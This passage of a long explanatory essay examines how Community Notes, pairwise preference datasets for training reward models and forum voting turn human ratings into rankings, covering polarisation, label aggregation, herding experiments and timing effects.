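An extra factor can always fit existing data a little better, so the researchers hid 2% of the ratings in a smaller release from July and tested how well the model predicted them. On the scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no factors, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. A third factor reduced it only to 0.289. When they shuffled the ratings at random, two factors gave no improvement, so the gain wasn't just a result of having more numbers to adjust.

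They then checked whether the second factor described people or only topics. They estimated raters' positions without any notes about COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings of notes on those subjects. The second factor improved the predictions for both.

The meaning of the second line is less certain. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine are far from the middle of the second line while notes about immigration are near it. They didn't measure trust directly, and they acknowledge that regional and language differences may explain part of the pattern. Raters also spread out along this line, whereas the more active raters form two groups on the political one.

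The second line seems to matter for what readers see. Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that divided raters least along the political line, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them by distance from the middle of the second line. X had published 71.5% of the notes nearest the middle and 11.7% of those furthest out. Without the 100-rating minimum, the ratio is larger (45.8% to 2.7%), but the comparison is less fair because notes far out on the second line also attract fewer ratings.

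The notes furthest out have lower intercepts whether the model uses one line or two, so adding a second line wouldn't get them published under the present rule. Andreou and Sirivianos warn against concluding that X is suppressing good notes because its model has too few dimensions. Some of these notes may just be less helpful. But a one-line model loses the reason for a low score, since it treats a note with strong support at one end of the second line much like a note that nobody finds especially useful.

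A platform that knew about both lines would still have to choose whether to require agreement across both or accept agreement across either. If it required both, it would publish fewer notes than under the current rule. If it accepted either, it would publish more, including some that one side of a real dispute strongly rejects.

The second line also suggests another explanation for the fall in polarisation in 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, four days before the rule changed. In the 2026 data, notes about Ukraine are closer to the middle of the political line than notes about elections or immigration. A rise in notes about the war could therefore have made raters look less divided under any rule. Bertani and colleagues didn't examine topics separately, so their results can't rule this out.

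Even on the political line, requiring agreement means X publishes a smaller share of notes on contested content. In the June 2026 data, it had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Raters on both sides can usually agree that a cryptocurrency giveaway is fake. The lower rates on more divisive subjects could reflect worse notes as well as deeper disagreement, and the rates alone don't separate the two.

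The line depends heavily on the busiest 10% of raters, who gave 61.5% of the ratings, so the "people who usually disagree" are mostly the programme's most active volunteers. Wojcik and colleagues found that people mostly rated notes they came across while using Twitter normally, so someone who followed an author was more likely to rate notes on that author's tweets.

### What "Needs More Ratings" hides

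Every note starts as Needs More Ratings, and only contributors can see it while it has that status (Mohammadi et al., 2026). X then updates the status as ratings arrive, so a note can be published and later lose that status.

A shortage of ratings is often, but not always, the only reason a note has the status "Needs More Ratings". R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, reports that the vast majority of notes never receive enough ratings, whether a person or one of X's approved AI accounts wrote them. X published 8.9% of the human-written notes and 18.0% of the AI-written ones.

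But a note can also stay in this status with hundreds of ratings because the two camps disagree about it. More ratings in the same proportions would barely change P. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published only 18.3% of notes with at least 50 ratings, and only 0.45% of those that divided raters strongly on the political line but not on the second one. "Camps Disagree" would be a more accurate label for many of these notes.

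Notes in Greek show the opposite problem. X published a smaller share of them mostly because they had too few raters. It had published 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes in the data. Greek notes divided raters less than average on the political axis, but their median number of ratings was 19, compared with 37 overall. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, close to the overall figure.

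An ordinary reader can't tell whether a note is short of ratings, stuck between camps, or getting a lukewarm reception from both, but a researcher with the public data can. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2025) shows one record from this data. At 20:22:11 UTC on 10 September 2025, a rater identified by a long code marked a note helpful and ticked a box to say it was clear. To tell the situations apart, a researcher can use these codes to estimate where each of a note's raters stands. X also releases a history of each note's status, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

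The ratings may not stay available. According to an older Birdwatch guide, when someone deletes a rating, it disappears from later releases, although the history of the note's status remains. The July 2026 release had 55.7 million usable ratings, far fewer than the 212.9 million that Andreou and Sirivianos used from June. X offers only its latest release, so nobody can now download the June file from X to repeat their full analysis.

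Meta's version counts a person's ratings only after they have made ten. Its raters can choose only "helpful" or "not helpful", without the middle option that X offers. As of September 2026, Meta was still working out how to share information about the way different viewpoints affect which notes appear.

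## What a single choice between two answers records

Most public datasets of pairwise labels lack the rater codes that let researchers find camps in Community Notes. *HelpSteer 3*, NVIDIA's guide to a dataset it released in 2025, shows a typical record. The prompt asks for a JavaScript program that scrambles a sentence, and two answers follow. Three raters scored the pair −1, −3 and −2, each giving a short reason, and the overall score is −2, meaning that Response 1 is better. The record has no rater codes or times, so outsiders can't check how the rater who gave the −1 judged other pairs.

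### How developers collect the labels

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA produced these records. The company took prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations and had two different language models answer each one. Three to five people then judged each pair independently. They could search the internet but couldn't ask a language model for help. Each person chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or "Neither response is valid". There was no option for a tie.

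The instructions partly define what "better" means. For example, people judging code had to consider whether it had enough comments. Training may matter too. Raters hired through one company gave more strong verdicts than those hired through another. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies had trained their raters differently, although the second group may also have had easier prompts.

NVIDIA had already ruled out ties in an earlier dataset. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that they wanted to stop raters from avoiding a choice and make them look closely at small differences. Other developers allow ties, for instance as the midpoint of a five-point scale. LMArena (2025), a website where visitors put questions to two anonymous models, records whether the first model won, the second won, they tied, or both were bad.

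Datasets also differ in how many people judge each pair and in what the release shows about those people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare their dataset, Community Alignment, with two older ones, HH and PRISM. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studies MultiPref, which has labels from both ordinary crowd workers and screened experts.

| Dataset | Raters | Judgments per prompt or pair | What the release keeps about raters |
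|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | One | Nothing that separates one rater from another |
| PRISM | 1,500 | One | Each rater's own choices |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | At least ten on 2,582 prompts | Each rater's own choices |
| MultiPref | Crowd workers and experts | Two from each group | Each label and the group it came from |
| HelpSteer3 | Over 6,400 | Three to five, with up to three released | Separate scores without identities |
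| LMArena's 2025 release | Site visitors | One | A code for each session |

With PRISM, a researcher can follow one person across many choices, but no two people judged the same pair. HelpSteer3 has several people's judgments of the same pair, but a researcher can't follow one person from pair to pair. Community Alignment lets a researcher follow individuals and compare different people's judgments for some of its prompts. LMArena's session codes link votes within a single conversation, but this helps only a little because about 70% of votes are the first in their session.

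### From a 60 to 40 split to a reward gap

For P and R, the Bradley–Terry formula is:

probability of preferring P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of P − score of R))

Solving the formula for the gap between the scores gives ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the share of comparisons that P wins. The gap is zero when the comparisons split evenly.

Suppose the two camps compare P with R. All 60 members of camp A prefer P and all 40 members of camp B prefer R, so P wins 60% of comparisons and the gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.405. If 100 nearly indifferent people replaced them, each picking P with probability 0.6, the labels would be the same on average, and so would the gap.

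A third possibility is that 20 people prefer P and the other 80 have no preference but pick at random because the form has no tie option. P gets 20 votes from the first group and about 40 from the second, which again makes about 60.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal the average preference but not how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, random variation in their answers, or people who have no preference but must choose anyway. Collecting more labels doesn't help. Developers could tell these sources apart by asking some people the same question twice and letting people say they have no preference.

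| Case | Two different people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | Picks "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed camps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearly indifferent people | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 20 prefer P, 80 have no preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Real results would be messier, because some of the nearly indifferent people would probably choose "no preference" too, and people who remember their first answer would look more consistent than they are. The method also needs a lot of labels. Saravanan and colleagues' simulations gave each question 512 ordinary labels plus up to 64 repeated pairs, far more than a pair of answers gets in most public datasets.

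Repeated questions also can't distinguish camps from stable individual tastes, because in both cases people would give the same answer twice.

If each person labels only one pair, even labels from infinitely many people may not reveal the camps. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves this with a population whose two halves have exactly opposite tastes. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

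Their remedy is to have each person choose the best of three answers. If half of people rank a left-wing answer first, a neutral one second and a right-wing one third, and the other half rank them in reverse, every pair splits evenly. But when they choose from all three, half pick the left-wing answer, half pick the right-wing one and nobody picks the neutral one, whereas indifferent people would pick each about a third of the time. The general result assumes that each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, and that the answers vary enough. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* reports a related proof that two-way comparisons alone cannot reveal anything about how preferences correlate, but rankings of three can.

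### One label, soft labels and majority labels

If 100 judgments of P against R split 60 to 40 for P, a developer can, for example, keep those shares as a soft label or keep only the fact that P won as a majority label. Many developers don't have this choice because they pay for only one judgment per pair.

If that one judgment comes from camp A, the record shows that P beat R but not that 40% disagree. Less is lost across a whole dataset. If thousands of similar pairs are each labeled by a different random person, about 40% of the labels will come from camp B, and a reward model that treats those pairs alike will still learn a gap near 0.405.

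Soft labels give this gap from a single pair, but they require several raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) could use only datasets with at least two judgments of each answer in its experiments, and in one of these datasets the "raters" were other reward models. Soft labels from small panels are also coarse. Three people can split only 3–0, 2–1, 1–2 or 0–3, so a panel of three cannot record a 60 to 40 split.

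Majority labels cause trouble because training on them always favors a larger gap. When P is labeled the winner, the training loss is ln(1 + e^−gap), a penalty that training tries to minimize. It is 0.693 when the gap is 0, 0.313 when the gap is 1 and 0.007 when the gap is 5, and it keeps falling without ever reaching zero. With a soft label, the 40% who prefer R add a penalty that grows with the gap, so the total is lowest when the gap is 0.405.

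In practice, developers limit the gap, for example by stopping training early or penalising large scores. With a penalty of 0.01 × gap², the majority label gives a gap of about 2.8, which predicts that 94% of people prefer P. The soft label gives a gap of 0.37, which predicts 59%. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent AI systems have nevertheless used majority labels, treating the split as noise.

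Hiring more raters makes this worse if the developer keeps only the winner, because a majority vote discards camp B's votes just as it would discard random mistakes. With panels of three drawn at random from our 100 people, P would win about 65% of the majority votes, and the fitted gap across many such panels would be 0.61. With panels of 101 drawn from a large population split 60 to 40, P would win about 98% of the majority votes, and the gap would be about 3.9.

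NVIDIA's filtering is even stricter than a majority vote. For each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three scores closest to each other and dropped the pair if those scores differed by more than two points. They then averaged the three, rounded to the nearest whole number and dropped any pair whose result was zero. The scale runs from −3 to 3 without a zero, so two people who prefer different answers are always at least two points apart. Their scores can pass the first filter only if they are −1 and 1, and then the average of the three rounds to zero. So no pair reaches the reward model if its three remaining raters disagree about which answer is better. With five raters, a 3–2 split can look unanimous because the filter may discard both dissenting scores as outliers.

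The first filter removed 10% of tasks, and 22% of samples came to zero. Agreement between raters rose from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of that rise is automatic, since the filters deleted the disagreements. Wang and colleagues filtered such cases because, they say, nobody can be confident of the true preference. This is reasonable for code, where one rater may have missed a bug, but contested content may have no single true preference. If three random members of our two camps judged P against R, the pair would survive filtering only 28% of the time, and P would win 77% of the surviving pairs.

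Strength of preference can be lost when data is prepared for training. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, a script that prepares HelpSteer3 for training, checks only whether the overall score is above or below zero, so it treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. If the score is zero, the script compares Response 1 with itself, which teaches the model nothing about either answer. Developers can use the strength, for example by giving strong preferences more weight in the loss, as Wang and colleagues did in some experiments.

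### What comparisons do better than votes

A comparison fixes some problems with votes. The rater sees both answers, so neither gains an advantage from being seen by more people. Raters usually don't know what anyone else chose, which prevents herding. Comparisons also cancel out leniency, because even someone who upvotes everything has to pick one of the two answers.

Comparisons can pick up smaller differences as well. The raters for HelpSteer2-Preference also scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 0 to 4. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

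Conditions still aren't completely equal when a rater sees both answers. In the same dataset, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or people may favour whatever they read last. Randomising the order would stop a preference for the last answer from favouring any particular model. On LMArena, a visitor's earlier choices also affect later comparisons, because the winning answer becomes part of the conversation that the next two models receive.

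### What a forced choice leaves out

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so a choice between two excellent answers looks the same as a choice between two terrible ones. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. A choice between them doesn't record when both are wrong, whereas a downvote on each would.

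Adding a "both bad" button helps only if someone uses the votes it collects. In HelpSteer3, the developers removed a pair if even one rater said that neither response was valid. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a system for comparing AI agents, stores "both unacceptable" as a separate label but counts it as a tie when calculating ratings, because that label expresses no preference between the two.

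Ties can lose information too. *CoArena* follows the usual practice of counting a tie as half a win for each side. If 20 people choose P and 80 choose "tie", P again gets 60%, as if the 80 had picked at random. If the developer discards the ties instead, P wins 100% of the remaining votes.

It isn't clear what people mean by a tie. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of LMArena votes in which 30–40% were ties. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' overall ratings barely mattered. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) measures closeness by head-to-head results instead, and finds that it does matter. The median tie rate was 21.1% among pairs of models that won about equally often, and ties became rarer as one model won more often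 than the other. Both findings could be true, since two models with similar overall ratings may still be unevenly matched head to head.

A person may also be unable to choose because they are indifferent or because they are torn, a distinction Flanigan and Si (2026) draw in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag doesn't care, whereas someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers cares a great deal about both. A forced choice records either state as an ordinary label. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

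Some preferences concern a whole pattern of decisions. For example, a person might want a chatbot to be equally critical of all political parties, but can't express that by choosing between two answers about one party.

Raters can choose only from what the developer shows them. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that they differed widely in the values they wanted answers to reflect. But when a model wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. If both answers in a pair are secular, even a representative panel's choices can't show how many people would have preferred a religious one.

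Most panels aren't representative. Of the 3,603 people who labeled Community Alignment, 2,215 belong to subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and HH was collected without any attempt at balance. Expertise also affects labels. Jha found that experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. These were probably the easier pairs, since the two experts disagreed with each other on about half of the full dataset. Ranking six models by either group's labels gave the same order, so the differences mostly cancelled out in the averages. Jha expects reward models to be more sensitive to these differences because they learn from individual labels, but didn't test this.

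When camps have opposite preferences, the make-up of the panel can decide the result. If a developer hired 30 people from camp A and 70 from camp B, P would win 30% of comparisons against R, and the gap would fall from 0.405 to −0.847 without anyone changing their mind.

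## How the time of posting, voting and counting changes the result

Forum readers see only the answers that exist when they arrive, usually in an order shaped by earlier votes, whereas someone who compares two answers for a developer sees both at once.

Suppose 1,250 people have seen an early answer to a question and 250 have seen a later one. The early answer has gained 4 net votes per 100 viewers, for a net score of 50, and the later answer has gained 10 per 100, for a net score of 25. The early answer ranks first, although the later one gained two and a half times as many net votes per viewer.

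Whether L catches up depends on how many new viewers each answer gets. If both get the same number, they draw level after about 417 more viewers each. But a page sorted by score puts E on top, and many readers stop before they reach the bottom. If E gets more than two and a half times as many new viewers as L, its lead keeps growing, even if people vote the same way as before.

Comparing votes per viewer is fairer, but it can also mislead. The 250 people who saw L may be patient readers who scroll all the way down, and patient readers might upvote more answers in general. To rule this out, a site would have to show both answers to similar people.

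### Early replies on mental-health forums

Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024), in *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, studied early replies in 11 Reddit communities about mental health. They collected about 3.16 million direct replies to 96,123 posts, each of which had at least ten. They had ChatGPT-4 rate every reply from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including relevance, empathy and practical advice, and averaged the seven ratings.

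Replies posted in the first half hour had lower average quality than those posted in the next half hour, and quality stayed mostly flat after the first hour. Yet earlier replies tended to get a larger share of the upvotes in their thread.

Early replies would have some advantage even if everyone voted at random, because people can vote on them for longer. To estimate that advantage, Ye and colleagues simulated voters who arrived at a steady rate and each picked a random reply from those already posted. The real votes favoured early replies more than the simulated ones did. Ye and colleagues think ranking explains the difference, since early replies tend to reach the top and readers pay most attention there. But many real voters may arrive soon after the post appears, which would give early replies a larger advantage than in the simulation, even if ranking had no effect.

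Part of the mismatch between votes and quality came from the way Reddit breaks ties. Many replies in a thread had the same number of upvotes, and Reddit puts the older ones first. In this order, the top tenth of replies in each thread had lower average quality than the next tenth. When the researchers put tied replies in random order instead, the top tenth had higher average quality.

They also estimate that sorting by ChatGPT-4's ratings would raise the average quality of the top reply by 39%, from 5.63 to 7.83. This probably overstates the benefit, because they used the same ratings to choose the reply and to judge it. A reply that ChatGPT-4 overrated would be more likely to reach the top, and its inflated rating would then count as an improvement. The ratings also don't show whether the person who asked for help found a reply useful.

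### Does seeing a score change how people vote?

Exposure affects how many people vote on an item, while herding affects what people do once they see it. Ordinary voting records can't easily separate herding from quality, because a comment with a high early score may do well later simply because it is good. Researchers therefore add votes at random and measure how later votes change.

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013) reports an experiment on a news-sharing site in which new comments randomly received an upvote, a downvote or no added vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The extra upvote made a positive rating 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average.

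The extra downvote had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), one of the three researchers, explains in a summary titled *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some people followed the negative vote while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. A final score near the control group's average could therefore hide two opposite influences.

An early vote could raise a score by attracting more favourable voters or by changing what people think. The researchers compared these explanations using data on the same users over time. Both kinds of added vote drew more people to vote, but there was little sign that they attracted a different type of person. The share of upvotes did change within groups of similar users, which suggests that at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. The size of the effect also depended on the topic and on whether people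 were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies, so the 25% is an average and subtracting it would not correct an individual score.

Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran two similar experiments on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014, reported in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. Every two minutes, one program picked the newest post on the site and another picked the newest comment on a post that was gaining popularity. After a delay of up to an hour, the programs randomly added an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Four days later, the researchers recorded the final scores and removed their own votes from the totals.

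The first experiment covered 93,019 posts and the second 96,486 comments. (The paper's introduction gives 128,316 comments, which is the total one gets by counting the downvoted group twice.)

| Experiment | Effect of a random upvote on the average final score | Effect of a random downvote on the average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik et al., comments | +25% | No significant effect |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
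| Glenski and Weninger, comments | No significant effect | −37.4% |

The Reddit averages mostly reflect a small number of successful posts and comments. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the post experiment, found that at least half of the posts finished with a score of 2 or less. The extra upvote didn't change the median score, but it made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. The extra downvote lowered the median from 2 to 1 without reducing a post's chance of a very high score.

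The results for comments are less secure. Upvoted comments did not score significantly higher on average than untouched ones, but tests comparing the whole distribution of scores did find a difference. The groups were also unequal in size, with 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted and 28,952 untouched. Gaps this large would almost never happen if each comment had an equal chance of joining each group. Some comments may have dropped out of the data for reasons related to the vote they received, in which case the 37.4% would partly reflect which comments remained.

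Downvotes may have had a lasting effect on Reddit but not on the other site because the two sites ordered comments differently. Glenski and Weninger point out that the other site listed the most recent comments first, so an extra vote changed a comment's score but not its position. On Reddit, an extra vote changes both. One downvote can push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit shows by default in a long thread, and people can't correct a bad score on a comment they never see. If this explanation is right, the Reddit experiments measured the combined effects of herding and exposure, and the 2013 experiment came closer to measuring herding alone.

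The extra vote had about the same effect on posts whether it came immediately or an hour later. On comments, an upvote after an hour had no detectable effect, perhaps because most of the thread's readers had already left.

Glenski and colleagues estimate that only about 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. When so few people vote, one early vote can make up much of the score the next reader sees. Two equally good posts could end up with different scores because one happened to get an early upvote, and someone comparing the scores later couldn't tell that this was the reason.

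### How long does a community note take to appear?

Timing affects Community Notes even though the system doesn't sort notes by a running total of votes. Published figures for the delay between a post and its note range from about 15 hours to nearly two days.

ISD, a research organisation, analysed a year of public data from X and found a median delay of more than 15 hours (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025, *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*). A case study in the same work, on false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, found an average delay of 46 hours. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 6,753 posts that received notes in spring 2023. A quarter had a note within 12 hours, half within about 23 hours and three quarters within 47.

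These figures are fairly easy to reconcile. A few very late notes can raise the average a lot without changing the median. For example, delays of 5, 10, 15, 40 and 160 hours have a median of 15 and an average of 46. The samples also differ. X has sped up its system since the spring of 2023, which may be why ISD's median is lower. The hurricane study looked only at false claims that had attracted a lot of attention during a crisis, and only 10% of those ever got a visible note. All of these delays leave out posts that never received a visible note, so they understate how long a false claim typically goes uncorrected.

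To measure the effect of the delay, Slaughter and colleagues estimated how each post would have spread without its note. They used a weighted average of posts that had spread similarly until the note appeared, but whose own proposed notes never appeared. Notes cut later reposts by 45.7% but total reposts by only 11.4%. The second figure is about a quarter of the first, so only about a quarter of the reposts expected without a note were still to come when the notes appeared.

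The same division works for notes that arrived at different speeds:

| Age of the post when its note appeared | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts | Share of reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.4% | 24.7% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 43.3% | 11.9% | 27% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.4% | 4.22% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 1.53% | 0.03% | 2% |

The first row roughly fits a repost half-life of about six hours, meaning that a post receives half of its reposts in that time. If the number still to come kept halving every six hours, about 82% of the reposts would already have happened when a note appeared after 15 hours. The later rows show a slower decline, possibly because posts that take a long time to get a note often spread slowly.

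A very late note may even bring an old post some new attention. Among posts that got a note after more than 47 hours, later views were 11.5% higher than estimated without a note, and later replies were 20.7% higher. Likes and reposts didn't rise, so the extra viewers don't seem to have endorsed the posts.

The delay arises partly because X requires agreement across camps, so it has to wait for ratings from people who usually disagree. The old 84% rule was faster partly because it needed only camp A's ratings to publish P.

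### Why do published notes disappear?

X keeps recalculating a Community Note's status after publishing it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X had displayed 43,782 of them, but 13,202 (30.2%) of the displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared.

Notes on political posts had about 18% higher odds of disappearing than notes on other posts. The odds were about 17% higher for notes on health posts and about 31% lower for notes on science posts. Notes on posts by verified accounts and by accounts with many followers were also more likely to disappear.

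The researchers counted ratings in 15-minute intervals, from four hours before a note appeared to four hours after. The number of ratings jumped by 39.3% when X displayed the note. The jump was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for notes that lasted.

To find out which raters caused the change, Chuai and colleagues compared each rater's history with the note writer's and classed the rater as similar, dissimilar, or neither. They then calculated a net score, upvotes minus downvotes, for each group in each interval.

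| Change when the note appeared (upvotes minus downvotes per 15 minutes) | Notes that lasted | Notes that disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | +0.154 | +0.503 |
| Similar raters | +0.087 | +0.298 |
| Dissimilar raters | −0.011 | −0.083 |

Similar raters became more positive and dissimilar raters more negative, and both changes were larger for the notes that disappeared. Net score (first row) rose more than three times as much for those notes as for the ones that lasted. A site that ranked notes by net score would have moved up the notes that X's bridging algorithm eventually took down.

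Dissimilar raters gave only 7.9% of the ratings in this eight-hour window. When Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without these raters, estimated helpfulness rose more for the notes that had disappeared than for those that had lasted.

Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarised rating explains the disappearances better than poor note quality does. They point out that dissimilar raters turned against notes that cited high-quality sources. This evidence is suggestive, but a note can cite a good source and still misrepresent it or miss the point of the post. Removing a note's most likely critics would also raise the scores of many bad notes. And people who disagree with a note may have good reasons that the first raters missed. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't separate honest disagreement from bias or an organised campaign.

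People do sometimes organise voting campaigns. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note on a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note reached helpful status about three hours after it was proposed. The account behind the claim then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note went back to "Needs More Ratings". The order of events doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty other similar appeals by this channel or another one.

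Some notes would lose their helpful status even if nobody reacted to seeing them displayed. A note can pass the threshold because its first few raters happened to like it, and later ratings then lower its score. One version of the Community Notes documentation describes how X tries to catch such notes. A separate model predicts whether a note that has just qualified will lose its status. If the model predicts that it will, X waits another 30 minutes for more ratings and publishes the note only if it still qualifies. X later rewrote this passage, so the current rule may differ.

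With a repost half-life of six hours, about 6% of the remaining reposts happen during a 30-minute wait before the note appears. That is a small loss if the wait prevents many mistakes. But waiting can't show how people will react once a note is public, so it should work better against lucky early ratings than against the polarisation that Chuai and colleagues found after display.

A dataset copied four hours after the Kennedy note appeared would record agreement across camps, but one copied two days later would not. X's public status history would show both states.

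### What could the time of a pairwise label reveal?

Posting order doesn't affect pairwise labels, but two kinds of timing could still add information: how long a rater took and when they chose.

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold on one side or the other, and a stronger preference usually gets there sooner. If v is the strength of the preference, a is the amount of evidence the person needs, and the noise has a standard size, then:

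probability of choosing the preferred answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(av)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2av. In the second, the function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. Because v is also in the denominator, the average time gets shorter as the preference gets stronger.

According to these formulas, decision times could distinguish the two camps from 100 nearly indifferent people, even though P wins about 60% of comparisons with R in both cases. Suppose that members of each camp choose their own side's answer 98% of the time, everyone needs the same amount of evidence to decide, and someone with no preference takes 20 seconds on average. The model then predicts an average of 19.7 seconds for the nearly indifferent people and 9.9 seconds for the camps.

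Decision times could help most when developers have only one label per pair, because a single choice doesn't show how close the decision was. They are also easy to collect, since the software that records the choice can record the time too.

Real decision times would be much harder to interpret. Raters have to read the answers first, so long answers take longer whatever raters think of them. Some raters read slowly, and others leave the page open while they do something else. To adjust for these habits, a developer would need several choices from each rater and a code linking that rater's choices.

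A quick choice can reflect a firm opinion, but it can also come from an inattentive rater who clicks at random to finish sooner. Asking the same question twice would help to tell them apart. Slow choices are ambiguous as well, since they may come from people who are either indifferent or torn.

The date of a label is also useful, because preferences can change. Suppose P won 80% of comparisons against R in 2024 but only 40% in 2026, with the same number of comparisons each year. Together, the labels give P 60%, the same figure as in the other two cases. A reward model trained on both years would learn a gap of about 0.405 in favour of P. If it were trained on the 2026 labels alone, it would learn a gap of the same size in favour of R. Without dates, a developer couldn't tell that most people now prefer R.

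Even with dates, the developer would need to find out why the result changed. People may have changed their minds, perhaps because they tired of a style of writing that once impressed them. The facts may have changed, so that P was right in 2024 and wrong in 2026. Or the developer may have hired more of its raters from camp B in 2026, which it could check if each rater kept the same ID over time.

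The time between repeated questions matters for the same reason. Someone who gives two different answers an hour apart was most likely careless or indifferent, but someone whose answers are two years apart may have thought carefully both times and come to a different view. A developer who treats both cases as noise could discard a real change of mind.

### Old answers that keep their votes

Votes on forums raise a similar problem, because a net score adds recent votes to old ones even when the correct answer has changed between them. In Python 2, an old version of the programming language, the line `print "hello"` displays "hello", but in Python 3 it causes an error. Upvotes from people who used the line successfully in Python 2 were correct at the time, but they still count towards the score after most readers have moved to Python 3.

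Suppose an old answer has a net score of 300 when somebody posts a corrected one. From then on, the old answer loses one net vote a month and the new one gains five. Readers prefer the new answer, but its score takes 50 months to match the old one's. It would take even longer if the old answer's position at the top kept people from seeing the new one.

The Wilson lower bound can still rank an outdated answer above a current one. If an old Python 2 answer has 320 upvotes and 20 downvotes, its bound is 0.911, while a new Python 3 answer with 12 upvotes and no downvotes gets 0.757. The formula assumes a fixed upvote share, but the old answer's true share fell when the language changed. More votes from the Python 2 years would make the estimate more precise but no more relevant to someone using Python 3.

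Looking only at recent votes would reveal the change, if there are enough of them. But the old answer is still better for people who maintain Python 2 programs. Old and new voters are then judging the answer as a response to different questions, and a note saying which version it applies to would help more than a different score.

Some answers also go out of date without causing a noticeable error. Advice about tax rules or a drug's side effects can look just as convincing after the rules or the evidence have changed. Readers can't easily test such advice, so they may keep upvoting it. Even recent votes would then be misleading, and someone would have to check the content itself.

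In a large dataset, it is easy to overlook how long each reply has been collecting votes. Ye and colleagues, for example, counted upvotes in December 2023 on comments that went back as far as 2005, so some had been collecting votes for many years and others were quite new. Comparing replies within a thread removes some of this difference, and some builders of training data also take posting times into account.

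### How Reddit's AI search uses early scores

Reddit Answers is a search feature that finds posts and comments across Reddit and uses a language model to combine them into one response. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, tested which comments the feature uses. They wrote 10,000 queries based on real posts from 20 communities where people seek advice or support, and submitted each query three times. They then collected the full threads behind the 30,000 responses, a total of 14.68 million comments.

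The comments that Reddit Answers used were posted a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. The median used comment scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread, while the median unused comment scored higher than 45%. Direct replies to the post made up 92% of the comments it used, compared with 53% of all comments.

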